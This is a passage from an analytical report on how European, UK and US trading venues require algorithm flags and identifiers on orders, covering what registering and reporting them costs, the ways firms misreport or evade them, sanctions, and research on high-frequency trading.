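Equiduct has relaxed the procedure over time. In November 2017, shortly before the EU rules took effect, it revised its specification so that it would no longer reject orders with invalid or missing short codes. In 2020, it began to let members send only the changes since their last upload, and in 2023 it introduced provisional codes that members can correct later. A mistake in the list therefore creates administrative work the next day instead of stopping a trade, but the venue's records can be incomplete for a while.

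Deutsche Börse's markets have a more elaborate system, described in *GUI* (2024), a user guide to the web interface through which members of the Frankfurt exchange, Eurex and the European Energy Exchange submit their lists. Members upload short codes and algorithm identifiers separately. An employee needs an account on the upload system and permission from the member's central coordinator. The system rejects files with the wrong type or structure, but it accepts a well-formed file even if individual entries contain errors. The employee must therefore also read the reports that follow during the day and after trading, which list the errors and any identifiers that are still missing.

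Deutsche Börse introduced this interface in October 2023, almost ten years after the first German identifiers. It added a form for manual entry in June 2024 and had added displays of missing and faulty entries by October 2024. Members can practise in a simulation environment and email a team of analysts with questions about failed entries. All of this costs the exchange money, but the guide gives no figures.

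Members register their algorithms with Tradegate Berlin Stock Exchange by emailing a table. The exchange's *Registration and Test of Trading Algorithms* (2026), in force since 1 January, requires members to test each algorithm in an environment the exchange provides before first using it. The duty also covers the algorithms of clients to whom a member gives direct electronic access. Algorithms that were already registered stayed registered, so members did not have to submit them again. The table's "tested" column allows the answer "n", although an algorithm should be tested before it is entered in the table.

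The test certificates that Frankfurt and other venues require are another form to sign, but signing costs much less than building a test environment, running the algorithm in it and examining the results. EU law would require tests even if orders carried no identifiers.

A firm that trades on many venues has to repeat the registration at each one, under different conditions. Tradegate allows 20 characters for an algorithm's code and UK reports allow 50, so a firm with long codes needs a shorter set for Tradegate. FIA (2026) complained to the British regulator about a similar problem with the codes that venues assign to completed trades. The formats differ between venues and sometimes change, and firms need separate controls for each. FIA suggested either a common format or a central register of the formats in use. Either would also suit algorithm identifiers, but agreeing on a format before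 every venue built its own system would have been cheaper.

### What the official estimates cover

The most detailed figures come from the FCA's November 2025 consultation paper, *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime*. The FCA estimated that firms spend £493 million a year on UK transaction reporting. It also estimated that excluding instruments tradable only in the EU would remove about 590 million transactions, or 8% of the total. This implies roughly 7.4 billion reportable transactions in 2024, at a cost of about seven pence each.

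The cost estimates rest largely on a voluntary survey of 115 investment firms, trading venues and reporting intermediaries, of which 55 replied. Some respondents could not separate out the cost of reporting particular instruments, and others could not separate UK from EU reporting costs. The FCA discarded clearly erroneous answers and reweighted the rest to resemble the industry, but reweighting does not correct for any firm that exaggerated its costs in the hope of lighter rules.

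The £493 million works out at about £365,000 for each of the roughly 1,350 investment firms, but this average is also misleading because a few very large firms account for most of the reporting. Among the firms that answered the survey, the mean number of reports in 2024 was about 55 million and the median was just under 500,000.

The FCA's analysis does not give a separate cost for identifying algorithms. Some fields take more work than others, since a firm can fill in a stored code automatically but may have to chase a client for a passport number. Dividing £493 million equally among the 65 fields, which gives about £15 million a year for the two algorithm fields, is therefore useless as an estimate. A few of the FCA's smaller estimates come closer to isolating the cost.

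| Item in the FCA's analysis | One-off cost | Annual cost or saving |
|---|---|---|
| Moving all firms to the new report format, with accompanying changes | £118.7 million | Not quantified |
| Adding a few fields and codes, mainly for trades sold as a package | £10.3 million | Cost of £6.8 million |
| Removing the people who made decisions from venues' reports | £0.3 million | Saving of £0.8 million |

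The additions in the second row give a rough idea of what a few extra fields cost once a reporting system exists. The £6.8 million a year works out at about £28,000 for each of the 242 firms that the FCA expected to report package trades, or about £5,000 if spread over all the investment firms. An algorithm's identifier changes less often than a price, so it may well cost less to report. The comparison suggests an annual cost in the thousands or tens of thousands of pounds for a typical firm, far below the total for transaction reporting.

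The saving in the third row relates to identifying people rather than algorithms. Venues must report trades by members that have no UK reporting duty of their own, and in 2024 these reports identified 10,663 individuals at 1,710 firms. Venues had to collect these individuals' personal details and were responsible for errors they could not easily detect. The FCA estimated that ending this requirement would save a typical venue about £26,000 a year. It also heard that the demand for personal data might be discouraging foreign firms from trading in the UK. Algorithm codes contain no personal data, so neither objection applies to them.

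The largest figure in the table, £118.7 million, is the cost of changing a common format that is already in use. That averages almost £88,000 per firm, even though the new format contains fewer fields. FIA warned that firms might also have to run the old and new formats side by side to correct earlier reports.

### What the reforms did with the algorithm fields

The FCA's final rules cut the transaction report from 65 fields to 52, as proposed. According to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA final rules on improving the UK transaction reporting regime* (2026), the FCA adopted its proposals largely unchanged. The FCA expects the annual cost of reporting to fall to about £385 million, a net saving of £108 million. None of that saving comes from the two algorithm fields, which the FCA kept.

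In its final rules, made on 30 July 2026, the FCA kept the algorithm codes for the investment decision and the execution, as fields 51 and 52. It removed two neighbouring fields, which gave the country of the branch supervising each decision-maker, because it had not used them in market abuse enquiries often enough to justify their cost. Keeping the algorithm codes suggests that the FCA considers them worth having, although firms bear most of the expense.

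The consultation paper proposed that venues reporting for members outside the reporting regime leave the field blank when a person made the decision. The final rules require the code NPEX instead, so the FCA can tell a human decision from a forgotten entry. In their own order records, however, venues must leave the field blank for a human decision by such a member, so a blank there could mean either.

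FIA had supported removing these people and wanted the FCA to go further by dropping individuals from all members' order records, but the FCA did not adopt that suggestion. FIA did not object to the algorithm codes. This is weak evidence that members find the codes tolerable, because the consultation did not propose removing them and FIA was answering the FCA's questions.

One sentence in the final rules almost certainly has "52" where it should have "50", and read literally it would exempt most trades from identifying the algorithm. The sentence makes fields 41 to 52 inapplicable when a report names an instrument on the FCA's published list, because the FCA can take the instrument's details from the list. But those details end at field 50, and the list cannot show which algorithm a firm used. The FCA could clear this up through a consultation on the technical format, validation rules and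 new guidelines, which *PS26/15*, the policy statement accompanying the rules, scheduled for October 2026.

The EU's reform has moved more slowly. ESMA consulted in 2024 on revising the standards for transaction reports and order records, and paused the revision in 2025. *Horizon scan improvements to the UK transaction reporting regime*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, mentions a further ESMA consultation in June 2025. In a November 2025 paper, the FCA still called the outcome uncertain. It assumed that the UK and EU regimes would stay broadly aligned and warned that divergence would raise costs for firms active in both markets.

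### The identifier and the inventory behind it

A firm that uses identifiers needs an inventory of its algorithms that records the owner, description and change history of each. EU rules on testing, change logs and emergency cancellation already require much of this information. The identifier adds the cost of choosing a code, inserting it into orders and reports, and registering it with each venue. No official estimate separates this cost from that of the inventory, but a rough calculation shows how the two might compare.

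A hypothetical firm with 40 algorithms, each trading on five venues, would have to make 200 registrations. At ten minutes each, these would take about four working days and cost about £1,500, based on the FCA's figure of £350 to £390 for a day of compliance work. If the firm also spent half a day deciding where each algorithm begins and ends, that would take 20 days. If each algorithm then had six material changes a year, and each change took two hours to describe, approve and record, the records would take another 60 days. Together, the decisions and records would cost about £30,000 in the first year, excluding testing.

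These times are assumptions, and developers cost more than compliance staff, but registration would cost as much as the inventory only if each entry took more than three hours. The calculation leaves out the cost of the software that inserts the codes into orders, which a firm builds once and then maintains.

This may explain why practitioners complained so much about identifiers in 2014. Firms had to draw up an inventory and attach codes at the same time, and they blamed the identifier for both. The inventory also had to be more exact than an internal list, because an exchange's surveillance staff could compare it with the orders. Some of the inventory's cost therefore came from the identifier, even where other rules already required a list.

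The refund shop's expenses would likewise depend on the records it already keeps. If its software numbers every release and stores the release's prompt, tools and limits, adding that number to each refund would cost very little. If several teams edit the prompt by hand and nobody records who changed the refund limit, the shop must first establish what its agent consists of and who may change it. Most of the money would go into that work, which the shop would need to do for a reliable rollback even without tagging.

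## Wrong, coarse and evasive identifiers

The inventory and the registrations are of little use if the code on an order is wrong. Some firms use a wrong code by mistake, some interpret the rules to suit themselves, and some may hide an algorithm on purpose. Supervisors know most about the mistakes, because firms must report their own errors. Supervisors discover convenient interpretations by comparing how different firms apply the same rule. Deliberate evasion is the least documented, because firms that evade the rule do not report it and the published disciplinary decisions do not describe what the firms did.

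An identifier can fail in six main ways. The table shows how well a supervisor could detect each one from the order record alone. These assessments are based on what such a record contains, not on measured detection rates.

| Failure | Possible sign in the orders | Detectable from order data alone? |
|---|---|---|
| One code for many algorithms | Very different behaviour under one code | Grounds for suspicion, not proof |
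| Thousands of codes for one strategy | Many codes that behave alike | The number is visible, the reason is not |
| Old code kept after behaviour changed | A sudden break in one code's behaviour | Only if the change is large |
| Person named where an algorithm decided | One person making impossibly many decisions | Only at high volumes |
| Broker's code in place of the client's | A client order under the broker's code | The client's involvement, not its algorithm |
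| Automated trading declared manual | Unflagged orders at machine speed | Only if the algorithm is fast |

### Mistakes in the reporting chain

The FCA's *Market Watch 81* (2024), a newsletter for firms, draws on outside experts' reviews of individual firms to explain what causes errors in transaction reports. Errors often appeared when a firm changed its systems, and some came back after the firm had supposedly fixed them. Some firms took data from outdated tables. Others overwrote a venue's transaction code with an internal one, or let encrypted personal data flow into fields that should have identified a person. Algorithm codes can go wrong in the same way, though the newsletter does not discuss them.

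Suppose a firm replaces algorithm EX-07 with EX-08 but forgets to update the table that supplies the algorithm code to its reporting software. Every report will then name EX-07, and automatic checks will accept it because it is a genuine code in the right format. If the order messages draw on the same table, the venue's record will contain the same error, and only a comparison with the firm's own trading records will reveal it. UK firms must compare those records with samples of the data the FCA received, but the FCA found that some firms checked only certain fields or checked irregularly. A firm that checks only prices and quantities will miss an outdated algorithm code.

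The number of firms requesting data for these checks rose from 451 in 2018 to 745 in 2022, according to the FCA's *Market Watch 74* (2023). The number of firms notifying the FCA of reporting errors rose from 383 in 2018 to 428 in 2019, then fell to 346 by 2022. These notifications cover errors in all fields, not just those for algorithms. The fall may reflect fewer errors, since the FCA also saw data quality improve over the period. But firms that don't check their data may not find their errors, and some that the FCA contacted did not know they could request the data. Old errors can also become permanent, because the FCA's system rejects any report submitted more than five years after the trade.

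### One code for everything, or thousands

In its 2026 briefing, ESMA warned that a firm may treat its trading in many instruments and on many venues as one strategy, or may claim to have thousands of strategies. Supervisors then struggle to link disorderly or abusive conduct to the strategy responsible, particularly when a firm runs several algorithms at once. ESMA attributes this to the law, which requires firms to test and document their strategies but does not define what makes one strategy distinct from another. ESMA does not estimate how many firms do either. Its warning concerns strategies rather than the codes on orders, but the problem can also affect the codes because EU rules let a firm base a code on a strategy.

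Lumping several algorithms under one code can save a firm work, because it must test each strategy before using it, but it also makes misconduct harder to find. Suppose one code covers a market-making algorithm and an arbitrage algorithm, and the arbitrage algorithm begins to place orders that it always cancels, which misleads other traders about demand. A supervisor who looks up the code will find mostly ordinary quotes. The mixture may look odd, but it doesn't prove that the firm has merged two algorithms, because a single strategy can legitimately cover many instruments and markets.

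Splitting an algorithm's orders across many codes can keep it below the thresholds that exchanges use to detect trouble. If an exchange's software raises an alert when a single code cancels more than 1,000 orders in a minute, an algorithm that cancels 5,000 will set it off. If the firm spreads those orders evenly over 50 codes, each code has only 100 cancellations and there is no alert. The exchange can prevent this by also counting cancellations per member. It can easily see that a member uses thousands of codes and search for codes that trade the same contracts in the same way, but it cannot see whether the member has a good reason for using so many. Under the German rules, a system of ten instructions that always run in a fixed order can legitimately need 1,023 codes.

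Under one Eurex rule, a firm's choice of identifiers affects its own trading. The exchange rules of Eurex Deutschland (2026) require orders that a member's algorithms place on the member's own account to share a self-match prevention code if they have the same identifiers for the investment decision and the execution. The exchange's system then deletes orders that would otherwise trade with each other. A member that uses one identifier for two independent algorithms may therefore have some of their orders deleted, and will notice this without a supervisor's help. In a circular on the rule, Eurex strongly advised members to configure their algorithms so that their orders do not trade with each other.

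The same rule could give a member a reason to use two codes for one algorithm, so that its orders can trade with each other and create an appearance of activity. The exchange would have a good chance of catching this because it knows both sides of every trade and could look for pairs of codes from the same member that repeatedly trade with each other.

### An old code for new behaviour

If a firm keeps a code after the algorithm's behaviour has changed, the supervisor may mistake two algorithms for one. A large change would show up in the orders. For example, EX-07 might cancel 60% of its orders until 16 March and 95% from 17 March. Market conditions could also cause this without any change to the program, so the supervisor would need to check whether other members' algorithms also began to cancel more. The supervisor could not distinguish a small change, such as a slightly different way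 of choosing prices, from normal variation in trading.

Order data cannot show why the firm kept the code. The firm may not have noticed that the behaviour had changed, may have thought the change too small to count, or may have wanted to preserve a good record. If the code stands for a strategy, keeping it may be correct. The supervisor needs the change log to find out why, but a dishonest firm can leave the change out of the log too. An AI developer that changes a model without changing its name leaves its customers in a similar position.

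### A person's name on a machine's decision

In *Market Watch 74*, the FCA reported that some firms named the trader or portfolio manager who made a decision as primarily responsible for it, while others named a head of desk, a head of trading or another senior manager who oversaw the team. The FCA asked firms to consider whether it was appropriate to name managers who had little practical involvement in individual trades. It said that detailed information on the people and algorithms making specific decisions was the most useful for monitoring the market, but acknowledged that some cases require judgement.

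This finding concerns firms that named one person instead of another, but a firm's criteria for primary responsibility could also lead it to name a person instead of an algorithm. Suppose a program selects 200 shares to buy each morning and a portfolio manager approves the list in five minutes. If the firm's criteria assign responsibility to whoever approves the trade, it will name the manager 200 times, and nothing in the orders will look unusual. The supervisor would have good reason to ask questions if the firm named the manager for 40,000 decisions in a trading day of eight and a half hours, or about one every three quarters of a second.

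A firm that declares its orders manual also removes the algorithm flag. ESMA warns that some firms may justify this by pointing to a trader's approval, but under its test approval does not make an order manual. It does exempt algorithms that only inform a trader of an opportunity, provided the execution is not algorithmic either. A firm might therefore claim that its program only informs traders, even though they accept every price it suggests. The order record does not show whether a trader considered the price before accepting it.

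Speed can expose some undeclared algorithms, because no person can react to a new price within a millisecond or cancel 300 separate orders by hand in a second. But an algorithm that sends one order every few minutes can look like a person, and a firm could disguise a faster one by adding random delays. In these cases, the share of a firm's orders flagged as algorithmic may help. ESMA notes that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception, so a large dealer that flags none of its orders is worth investigating.

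The supervisor can also compare the orders with other records. Firms must notify the Hessian Ministry of Economic Affairs if they engage in algorithmic trading, and Eurex members may connect only registered third-party software to the exchange. Tradegate Berlin Stock Exchange's *BEKANNTMACHUNG Registrierung Test Algorithmen* links the code in the exchange's register to a specific field in the order message, so the exchange can search for codes that appear in orders but not in the register. These comparisons can catch a firm that completed one form and forgot another, but not one that hides an algorithm by leaving it out of every record.

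### The broker's code in place of the client's

A correct identifier does not always lead to the algorithm that started a trade, as with the German exception for orders that a broker's router has changed. Eurex also lets clients send orders through a broker's routing system under the ID of a trader at the broker who is responsible for the filter that checks the orders. When clients have direct market access instead, the broker must mark their orders as client orders. Surveillance staff can then see that a client is involved, but may have to ask the broker which algorithm created the order. They have to ask again if the client is passing on somebody else's order.

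Under the rules in Tradegate's *ANNOUNCEMENT Registration Test Algorithms*, brokers must regularly submit a list of the codes they have permanently allocated to clients with direct electronic access. The exchange can use this list to identify the client without asking the broker, but it still has to find out which of the client's algorithms was used.

Transaction reports divide the chain in a similar way, because the FCA does not expect firms to look past the party they dealt with, except when one firm passes on an order under an agreement that the receiving firm will report the details. A supervisor can follow a trade from one firm's report to the next only if each firm has reported, and some reports are missing. The FCA contacted firms that had sent no reports. These firms believed that the receiving firm was reporting for them, but some of the receiving firms replied that there was no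 such agreement. When the first firm's report is missing and its algorithm made the investment decision, that algorithm may not appear in any report. Order data from the exchange would not reveal the omission, but the supervisor could find it by asking the receiving firm who its client was and looking for that client's report.

### Fines for breaking the identification rule

Eurex Deutschland's *Publication of sanctions against trading participants* lists 45 sanctions between September 2021 and April 2026. At least three were for breaching the rule on identifying algorithmic orders and trading algorithms. The exchange's disciplinary committee fined TradeLink LLC on 15 September 2023 (Eurex Deutschland, 2023), Eagle Seven Europe B.V. on 5 April 2024 (Eurex Deutschland, 2024) and Flow Traders B.V. on 13 August 2024 (Eurex Deutschland, 2024). All three decisions are final. The announcements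 do not give the size of the fines, the facts of each case or how the exchange discovered the breaches.

The provisions cited give a few clues about what the firms did wrong. Flow Traders broke section 15(2) of the exchange rules, which covers both the flag and the identifier. TradeLink broke the first sentence of the corresponding paragraph under the old numbering. In the current rules, that sentence requires members to mark algorithmic orders when they enter them. If the wording was the same then, TradeLink's breach concerned only the flag. The notice about Eagle Seven cites only section 15 as a whole. It is not possible to tell whether any of the three firms made a mistake, interpreted the rule too generously or tried to conceal something.

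Eurex has more often punished breaches of rule 2.6 of its trading conditions, which does not concern identifiers. At least 17 of the 45 sanctions involve that rule, including one that Eurex Deutschland (2025) announced against MET Traders Limited and one of its traders.

In November 2025, the Frankfurt Stock Exchange's *Publication of sanctions and measures against trading participants* (Frankfurter Wertpapierbörse, 2025) had only one entry. The exchange had fined Virtu Financial Ireland, which it said had broken section 75 of its rules, on the ratio of orders to trades, in 2022 and 2023. The rule on marking algorithms is section 74, so the list showed no sanction for breaking it.

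National supervisors can impose sanctions as well. ESMA (2023) counted 281 sanctions under MiFID II in 25 member states in 2022, with fines totalling about €21 million. These totals cover all kinds of breaches of the directive, so they do not show how common sanctions over identifiers are.

The small number of known cases at the two Frankfurt exchanges may reflect good compliance. Members can correct missing and faulty entries in their lists long before anyone considers a fine. Unless it has something to hide, a firm that has already built an inventory also has little to gain from using the wrong code.

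Weak checking would produce equally few cases. The Frankfurt exchange can calculate a member's ratio of orders to trades from its own data, but its surveillance staff need information from inside the firm to prove that one code covers two algorithms. Eurex's surveillance office can demand documents and inspect a member's premises, but it has to know which members and documents to check.

A random audit would help to decide between these explanations. An exchange could select 300 orders, including some declared manual, and require the members to show how each one came about. If 1% of all orders had a wrong flag or identifier, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. A clean sample would therefore be good evidence that the error rate was below 1%, provided the auditors could recognise errors. They would probably find most outdated codes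 and overly broad definitions, but a firm that had falsified its internal records to match its orders could still pass.

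## What supervisors and researchers learned from the identifiers

When Karsten Hiestermann of the Hessian supervisor spoke in London in 2014, members were already flagging most of their orders, but surveillance staff had only a few months' experience with the data. Markets Media quoted him as saying that "the quality of surveillance suffered". He may have meant that introducing the identifiers disrupted surveillance for a while. But Eurex had used almost the same words about the automation of trading in March 2014, so he may instead have been describing the problem that led to the rule.

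Hiestermann made a modest claim for the identifiers. Staff still had to use their own judgement, but the data put them in a position to "ask questions". Eurex's list of problems before the rule took effect had been more ambitious:

- Surveillance staff received aggregated data that they could not break down properly.
- No single person at a member firm could explain its trading, and firms hesitated to share their strategies even with regulators.
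- Supervisors could not reproduce a trading decision afterwards.
- It was hard to prove that anyone had intended a violation when a machine had sent the orders.

An identifier helps directly with the first problem, because staff can use it to sort a member's orders by algorithm. It helps with the second mainly because the law also requires the firm to describe the algorithm on request. It does little for the third, because a number on an order does not preserve the program or the data the program received. It also does not show what the programmer intended, although investigators can use it to identify which program to ask about.

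### What the algorithm's code adds to the trader's

*What is an algorithm?* (Coombs, 2016) gives the fullest account of how surveillance staff hoped to use the codes. It draws on fifteen interviews with twenty people in 2014 and 2015, including a German regulator, a senior surveillance officer, specialists in trading software and compliance officers at trading firms.

BaFin describes the High-Frequency Trading Act as a response to the risks of speed and complexity. The surveillance officer told Coombs that speed was not much of a problem, because the exchange's software could already replay the market in slow motion. It was harder to work out what had caused what without knowing which of a trader's programs had produced an order.

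One of the software specialists explained that a single trader can create a thousand orders while running six strategies at once, and that a trader who manipulates the market usually does so in a small part of an otherwise legitimate business. If staff can separate orders only by trader, the legitimate orders hide the manipulative ones.

Coombs illustrates the benefit with layering, a form of manipulation in which a trader places orders to move the price, trades on the other side of the market and then cancels the first orders. Suppose a trader offers 500 contracts for sale, buys 50 as the price falls, and cancels the 500. If the orders carry only the trader's code, this looks like layering. The algorithm identifiers might show that a market-making algorithm placed the sell orders alongside buy orders of its own, while a different algorithm bought the 50 contracts for a client. The pattern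 could then be a coincidence. If one algorithm did everything, the surveillance office has a much better reason to demand a description of it. The identifiers alone cannot show whether the trader manipulated the market, because a trader could divide the manipulation between two algorithms. Coombs claims only that they give investigators a better place to start.

The surveillance officer also wanted to see how different firms' algorithms reacted to one another. If 100 traders each run six algorithms, there are 4,950 pairs of traders to compare but 179,700 pairs of algorithms. Staff could not examine that many by hand, so the codes are of little use for this purpose without software that picks out suspicious pairs. Coombs cites the scholar Nicholas Dorn, who had warned that very detailed market data would overwhelm regulators with information they could not interpret.

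The codes also meant different things at different firms. One firm told Coombs that it had assigned four since it began to comply, while another was issuing thousands a year. Coombs argues that this matters less than it seems, because surveillance staff need the codes to separate orders, not to describe each firm's software accurately. That argument is stronger for the firm with thousands of codes, since staff can group those that behave alike, than for the firm with four, if those four cover many different algorithms.

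### Effects inside the firms

German regulators had considered it impractical to read the algorithms' source code instead. Firms changed their algorithms every few weeks on average, and a manipulator was unlikely to hand over the incriminating part. When the regulators consulted the industry, they found that many firms could not explain their own programs. Only some of the largest high-frequency firms, which the regulators put at about 20% of the market, could supply documentation. Trading desks at banks said they had got their algorithms from somebody else and did not know exactly how they worked.

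This discovery came from asking firms about their algorithms, not from analysing the codes. The duty to assign codes then gave compliance officers a reason to keep asking. Several told Coombs that the rule had given them more authority with traders, who had previously brushed them off. At one firm, compliance officers sat in the trading room while traders modified code, and made the traders justify any claim that a change was not material. Another firm built a formula that weighted each of an algorithm's parameters and calculated when a change became material.

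Not every firm improved. The smaller firms Coombs spoke to complied in name only or not at all, and said they lacked the money and technical staff. Some of the larger firms had no systematic method because they believed their algorithms rarely changed materially.

Coombs acknowledges that this testimony is likely biased and calls the findings tentative. Compliance officers had gained status from the rule, and regulators had put a great deal of work into it. The evidence is also limited, because the quotations from the German regulators and the senior surveillance officer all come from interviews dated 21 April 2015, and Coombs could not interview the front-line staff who used the data every day. The Regulatory Review's *Evaluating Germany's Success in Regulating High-Frequency Trading* (2016) presents the findings more confidently, as "positive returns" for Germany's financial market, but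 its evidence is Coombs's study.

### Whether the codes solved any cases

Coombs had no figures on how many cases followed the rule's introduction. Neither the study nor Hiestermann's reported remarks describe an investigation in which an identifier revealed the culprit or shortened the search. The software specialist said staff could now ask a trader, for example, how algorithm number 5 interacts with numbers 3 and 4, but did not mention a case in which the answer mattered.

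The exchanges could probably test the claim with their own files. According to the surveillance officer, it made no sense to wait two, three or four weeks for the right information when algorithms were trading. An exchange could compare how long it took to identify the program behind each suspicious pattern it investigated in the year before April 2014 and in the year after. A fall from three weeks to two days would be strong evidence that the identifiers helped, unless the new surveillance software explained it.

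The FCA decided to keep the algorithm codes in its shortened transaction reports. This is indirect evidence that its investigators find the codes useful, but it does not show how often they use them or whether any case depended on them.

### Measuring machine trading

Labels can also show supervisors how much of the market is automated. Before they could rely on labels, supervisors had to infer this from other information, and their estimates varied widely. In *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets*, a report for ESMA, Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues (2014) used two methods to estimate how much high-frequency trading took place in 100 stocks from nine EU countries in May 2013. The first counted all of a firm's trading if high-frequency trading was its main business, and none of it otherwise. The second counted all of a firm's trading in a given stock if the firm changed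 or cancelled its orders in that stock quickly enough.

| Share of the market | By firm's main business | By lifetime of orders | Investment banks' part of the second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value traded | 24% | 43% | 22 percentage points |
| Number of trades | 30% | 49% | 23 percentage points |
| Number of orders | 58% | 76% | 19 percentage points |

Bouveret and colleagues treat the first estimate as a lower bound and the second as a likely upper bound. Investment banks account for most of the difference. The first method leaves out a bank's high-frequency desk because high-frequency trading is not the bank's main business. The second method can include the desk, but then it also includes the slower orders the bank executes for clients. Speed does not reliably distinguish investment banks from high-frequency firms either, because the fastest quarter of investment banks changed or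 cancelled orders more quickly than the median high-frequency firm.

A yes-or-no algorithm flag would not have solved this problem. A bank's high-frequency program and the program that splits up a pension fund's sale are both algorithms, so their orders would carry the same flag. Algorithm identifiers could have helped, because ESMA could then have measured the lifetime of orders for each program separately. (The report calls its first method the "HFT flag", but this is a label for firms and has nothing to do with the flag on orders.)

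By the time ESMA published its *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2021), trading venues could supply figures on algorithmic trading themselves. ESMA collected quarterly totals for 2018 and 2019 from 52 venues in 24 countries, divided into high-frequency trading, other algorithmic trading and non-algorithmic trading. High-frequency trading made up about 60% of share trading volume. In derivatives, non-algorithmic trading still accounted for about 70% of trades at the end of 2019.

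The measured share of algorithmic activity depended heavily on whether trades or orders were counted. According to ESMA's consultation paper for the review, *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2020), firms engaged in algorithmic trading entered most orders in derivatives, even though most trades were not algorithmic. ESMA suggested that market makers continuously quote prices and that most of these quotes never lead to a trade. A supervisor with only transaction reports would miss most of that activity.

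The algorithm flag can be used to separate algorithmic from other trading, but it cannot identify high-frequency trading by itself. The legal definition of high-frequency trading also requires fast infrastructure, such as a server beside the exchange's own, and a high rate of messages. One of the thresholds is an average of two messages per second in a single instrument, or about 61,000 in a trading day of eight and a half hours. A venue therefore has to combine the flag with other information about the firm. The 60% in the 2021 review does not show that high-frequency trading had grown since 2013, because the definitions and samples differ.

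The bond figures are also hard to interpret. Bond trading was almost entirely non-algorithmic until 2019, but by the third quarter of that year algorithmic trading other than high-frequency trading had reached about 80%. Trading may really have changed that quickly, or a few large firms or venues may have started to classify the same trading differently. ESMA cannot tell which happened from the quarterly totals. It would need to see which members' flags had changed and whether their order patterns changed afterwards.

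ESMA also counted notifications of algorithmic trading to supervisors in 18 countries. In total, 246 firms had notified the authority in their home country, and authorities had received 911 notifications about trading on venues in their territory. Such counts show who uses algorithms but not how much they trade. They can also contain errors. The final report lowered the number of notifications for German venues from 327 to 288 but left the total at 911, although the corrected figures add up to 872.

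### Studies of German futures trading

The best-known studies of Eurex trading use very detailed data, but their labels are not the ones the law introduced. Deutsche Bundesbank's *Significance and impact of high-frequency trading in the German capital market* (2016) examined futures on German government bonds (Bund futures) and on the DAX share index. The data covered a turbulent week in March 2014, a calm week in June 2014, and days with important economic news between July 2013 and June 2014.

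Each order in the data carried a marker, which was 1 for high-frequency traders and 0 for all others, including slower algorithms and human traders. Eurex had calculated this marker from the orders. It worked out how often orders would be expected to follow each other within microseconds, and gave a 1 to participants whose orders did so far more often. The central bank warned that the marker might differ from one based on the legal definition of high-frequency trading.

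The study found that high-frequency traders were less dependable in the turbulent week. For every 100 orders they placed in Bund futures, they deleted 77, compared with 72 in the calm week, while the ratio for other traders hardly changed. They also switched from trading against price movements in calm periods to trading with them under stress. *High-frequency trading in the Bund futures market* (Schlepper, 2016), the discussion paper behind much of this analysis, found that they contributed more than other traders to bringing news into prices, but added more to temporary noise than to lasting price changes.

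The marker cannot show whether the switch happened because a firm's algorithm reacted differently to a nervous market or because the firm turned off one algorithm and turned on another. A supervisor trying to prevent a repeat would need to respond differently in each case, and an algorithm identifier could have helped to tell them apart. The German duty began after the March week but before the June week, so the study could not have compared the two weeks by identifier.

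Hautsch, Noé and Zhang (2017), in *The Ambivalent Role of High-Frequency Trading in Turbulent Market Periods*, had better data, which identified the member and the trader account behind every message. The data covered Bund futures on 448 trading days from January 2014 to October 2015, and the period after the Brexit referendum in June 2016. The researchers classified accounts as high-frequency by speed, order activity and end-of-day positions, and checked the classification with experts at Eurex, where Noé worked.

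In the sample, high-frequency traders mostly acted as market makers around economic announcements. They bought and sold in roughly equal amounts, and earned most of their profits from the difference between their buying and selling prices. Just before an announcement, they widened that difference sharply. After the Brexit vote, they turned to aggressive bets on the direction of prices. They did not always profit from such bets, and lost money the day after the Greek referendum was announced in June 2015.

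This finding is more favourable to high-frequency traders than the central bank's, which was that they consumed more liquidity than they supplied immediately after American employment figures came out. The two studies cover different days and different intervals around the news, so they may both be right. They also define the traders differently. Hautsch and colleagues criticise exchange-supplied markers because outsiders cannot reproduce them unless the exchange discloses its full method.

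Several people may send orders through one trader account, and one person may run several programs through it, so the account alone may not show which program sent an order. The data fields that Hautsch and colleagues describe include no algorithm identifier, although German rules required one for most of the period they studied. With it, they could have checked whether the market-making programs became aggressive after the Brexit vote or other programs took over.

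More recent research has continued to classify traders by what they do. *Deutsche Borse HFT Research*, a project page, lists *Decoding the Flash* (2024), in which Gabin Taibi, Stefan Schlamp and Joerg Osterrieder propose sorting market participants by trading speed. This is a sensible choice for research on speed, because a measured reaction time does not depend on how a firm has interpreted a rule, and the identifier a firm assigns to an algorithm does not show how fast it is.

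### How much detail has proved useful

The flag is the easiest to justify because it allows a venue to count the orders that machines sent, and others can check the total. Researchers have also used a yes-or-no mark on Xetra orders to compare how algorithms and human traders place them. Even FinTech Futures, in its 2014 attack on the German identifiers, accepted that knowing a machine had generated a series of orders could help explain unusual trading.

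The identifier could plausibly help separate the programs behind one trader's code, which the flag cannot do. Surveillance staff say the identifier helps them, and their reasoning is sound. But the public evidence consists of interviews and one regulator's decision to keep the codes. It includes no documented case or measurement of time saved.

The value of version-level detail has been asserted but not demonstrated. The German rule comes closest to providing this detail, because it requires a new identifier when an algorithm's behaviour changes. Yet none of the people Coombs quotes describes comparing an old identifier with its successor to find a faulty update, and the Bund futures studies do not make that comparison.

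A researcher with access to Eurex's order record and the members' change logs could test how much new identifiers add to what the logs already show. For a few hundred updates, the researcher would look for a change in the algorithm's behaviour when the new identifier appeared, then try to find the same change using only the log and the time of each order. If both methods worked equally well, the new identifiers would have added little. They would be useful where the old and new versions ran side by side, or where the log gave the wrong date.

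## Different choices in the United States and India

European experience alone cannot show what supervisors would have missed without algorithm identifiers, because EU rules now require them on every trading venue. American futures exchanges require a mark on automated orders and the ID of a responsible operator, but no code for the algorithm. In India, the exchange approves each algorithm and issues the identifier itself. All three designs have proved workable. But comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the identifier, because the American marks cover futures, India's newest rules cover private investors, and the markets differ in many other ways.

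### An operator's ID on every American order

CME Group runs four American futures exchanges: CME, CBOT, NYMEX and COMEX. It told the federal derivatives regulator that its Rule 536.B requires whoever enters an order to fill in a list of fields accurately. These include the price, quantity, account, operator's user ID (up to 18 characters), and an algorithm flag, which is "Y" for a manual order and "N" for an automated one. CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator* (2020) explains the flag.

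For an automated system, the ID stands for the person or team that operates it. The location field also gives the operator's location, so if a trader in London controls a program on a server near Chicago, the order lists the United Kingdom.

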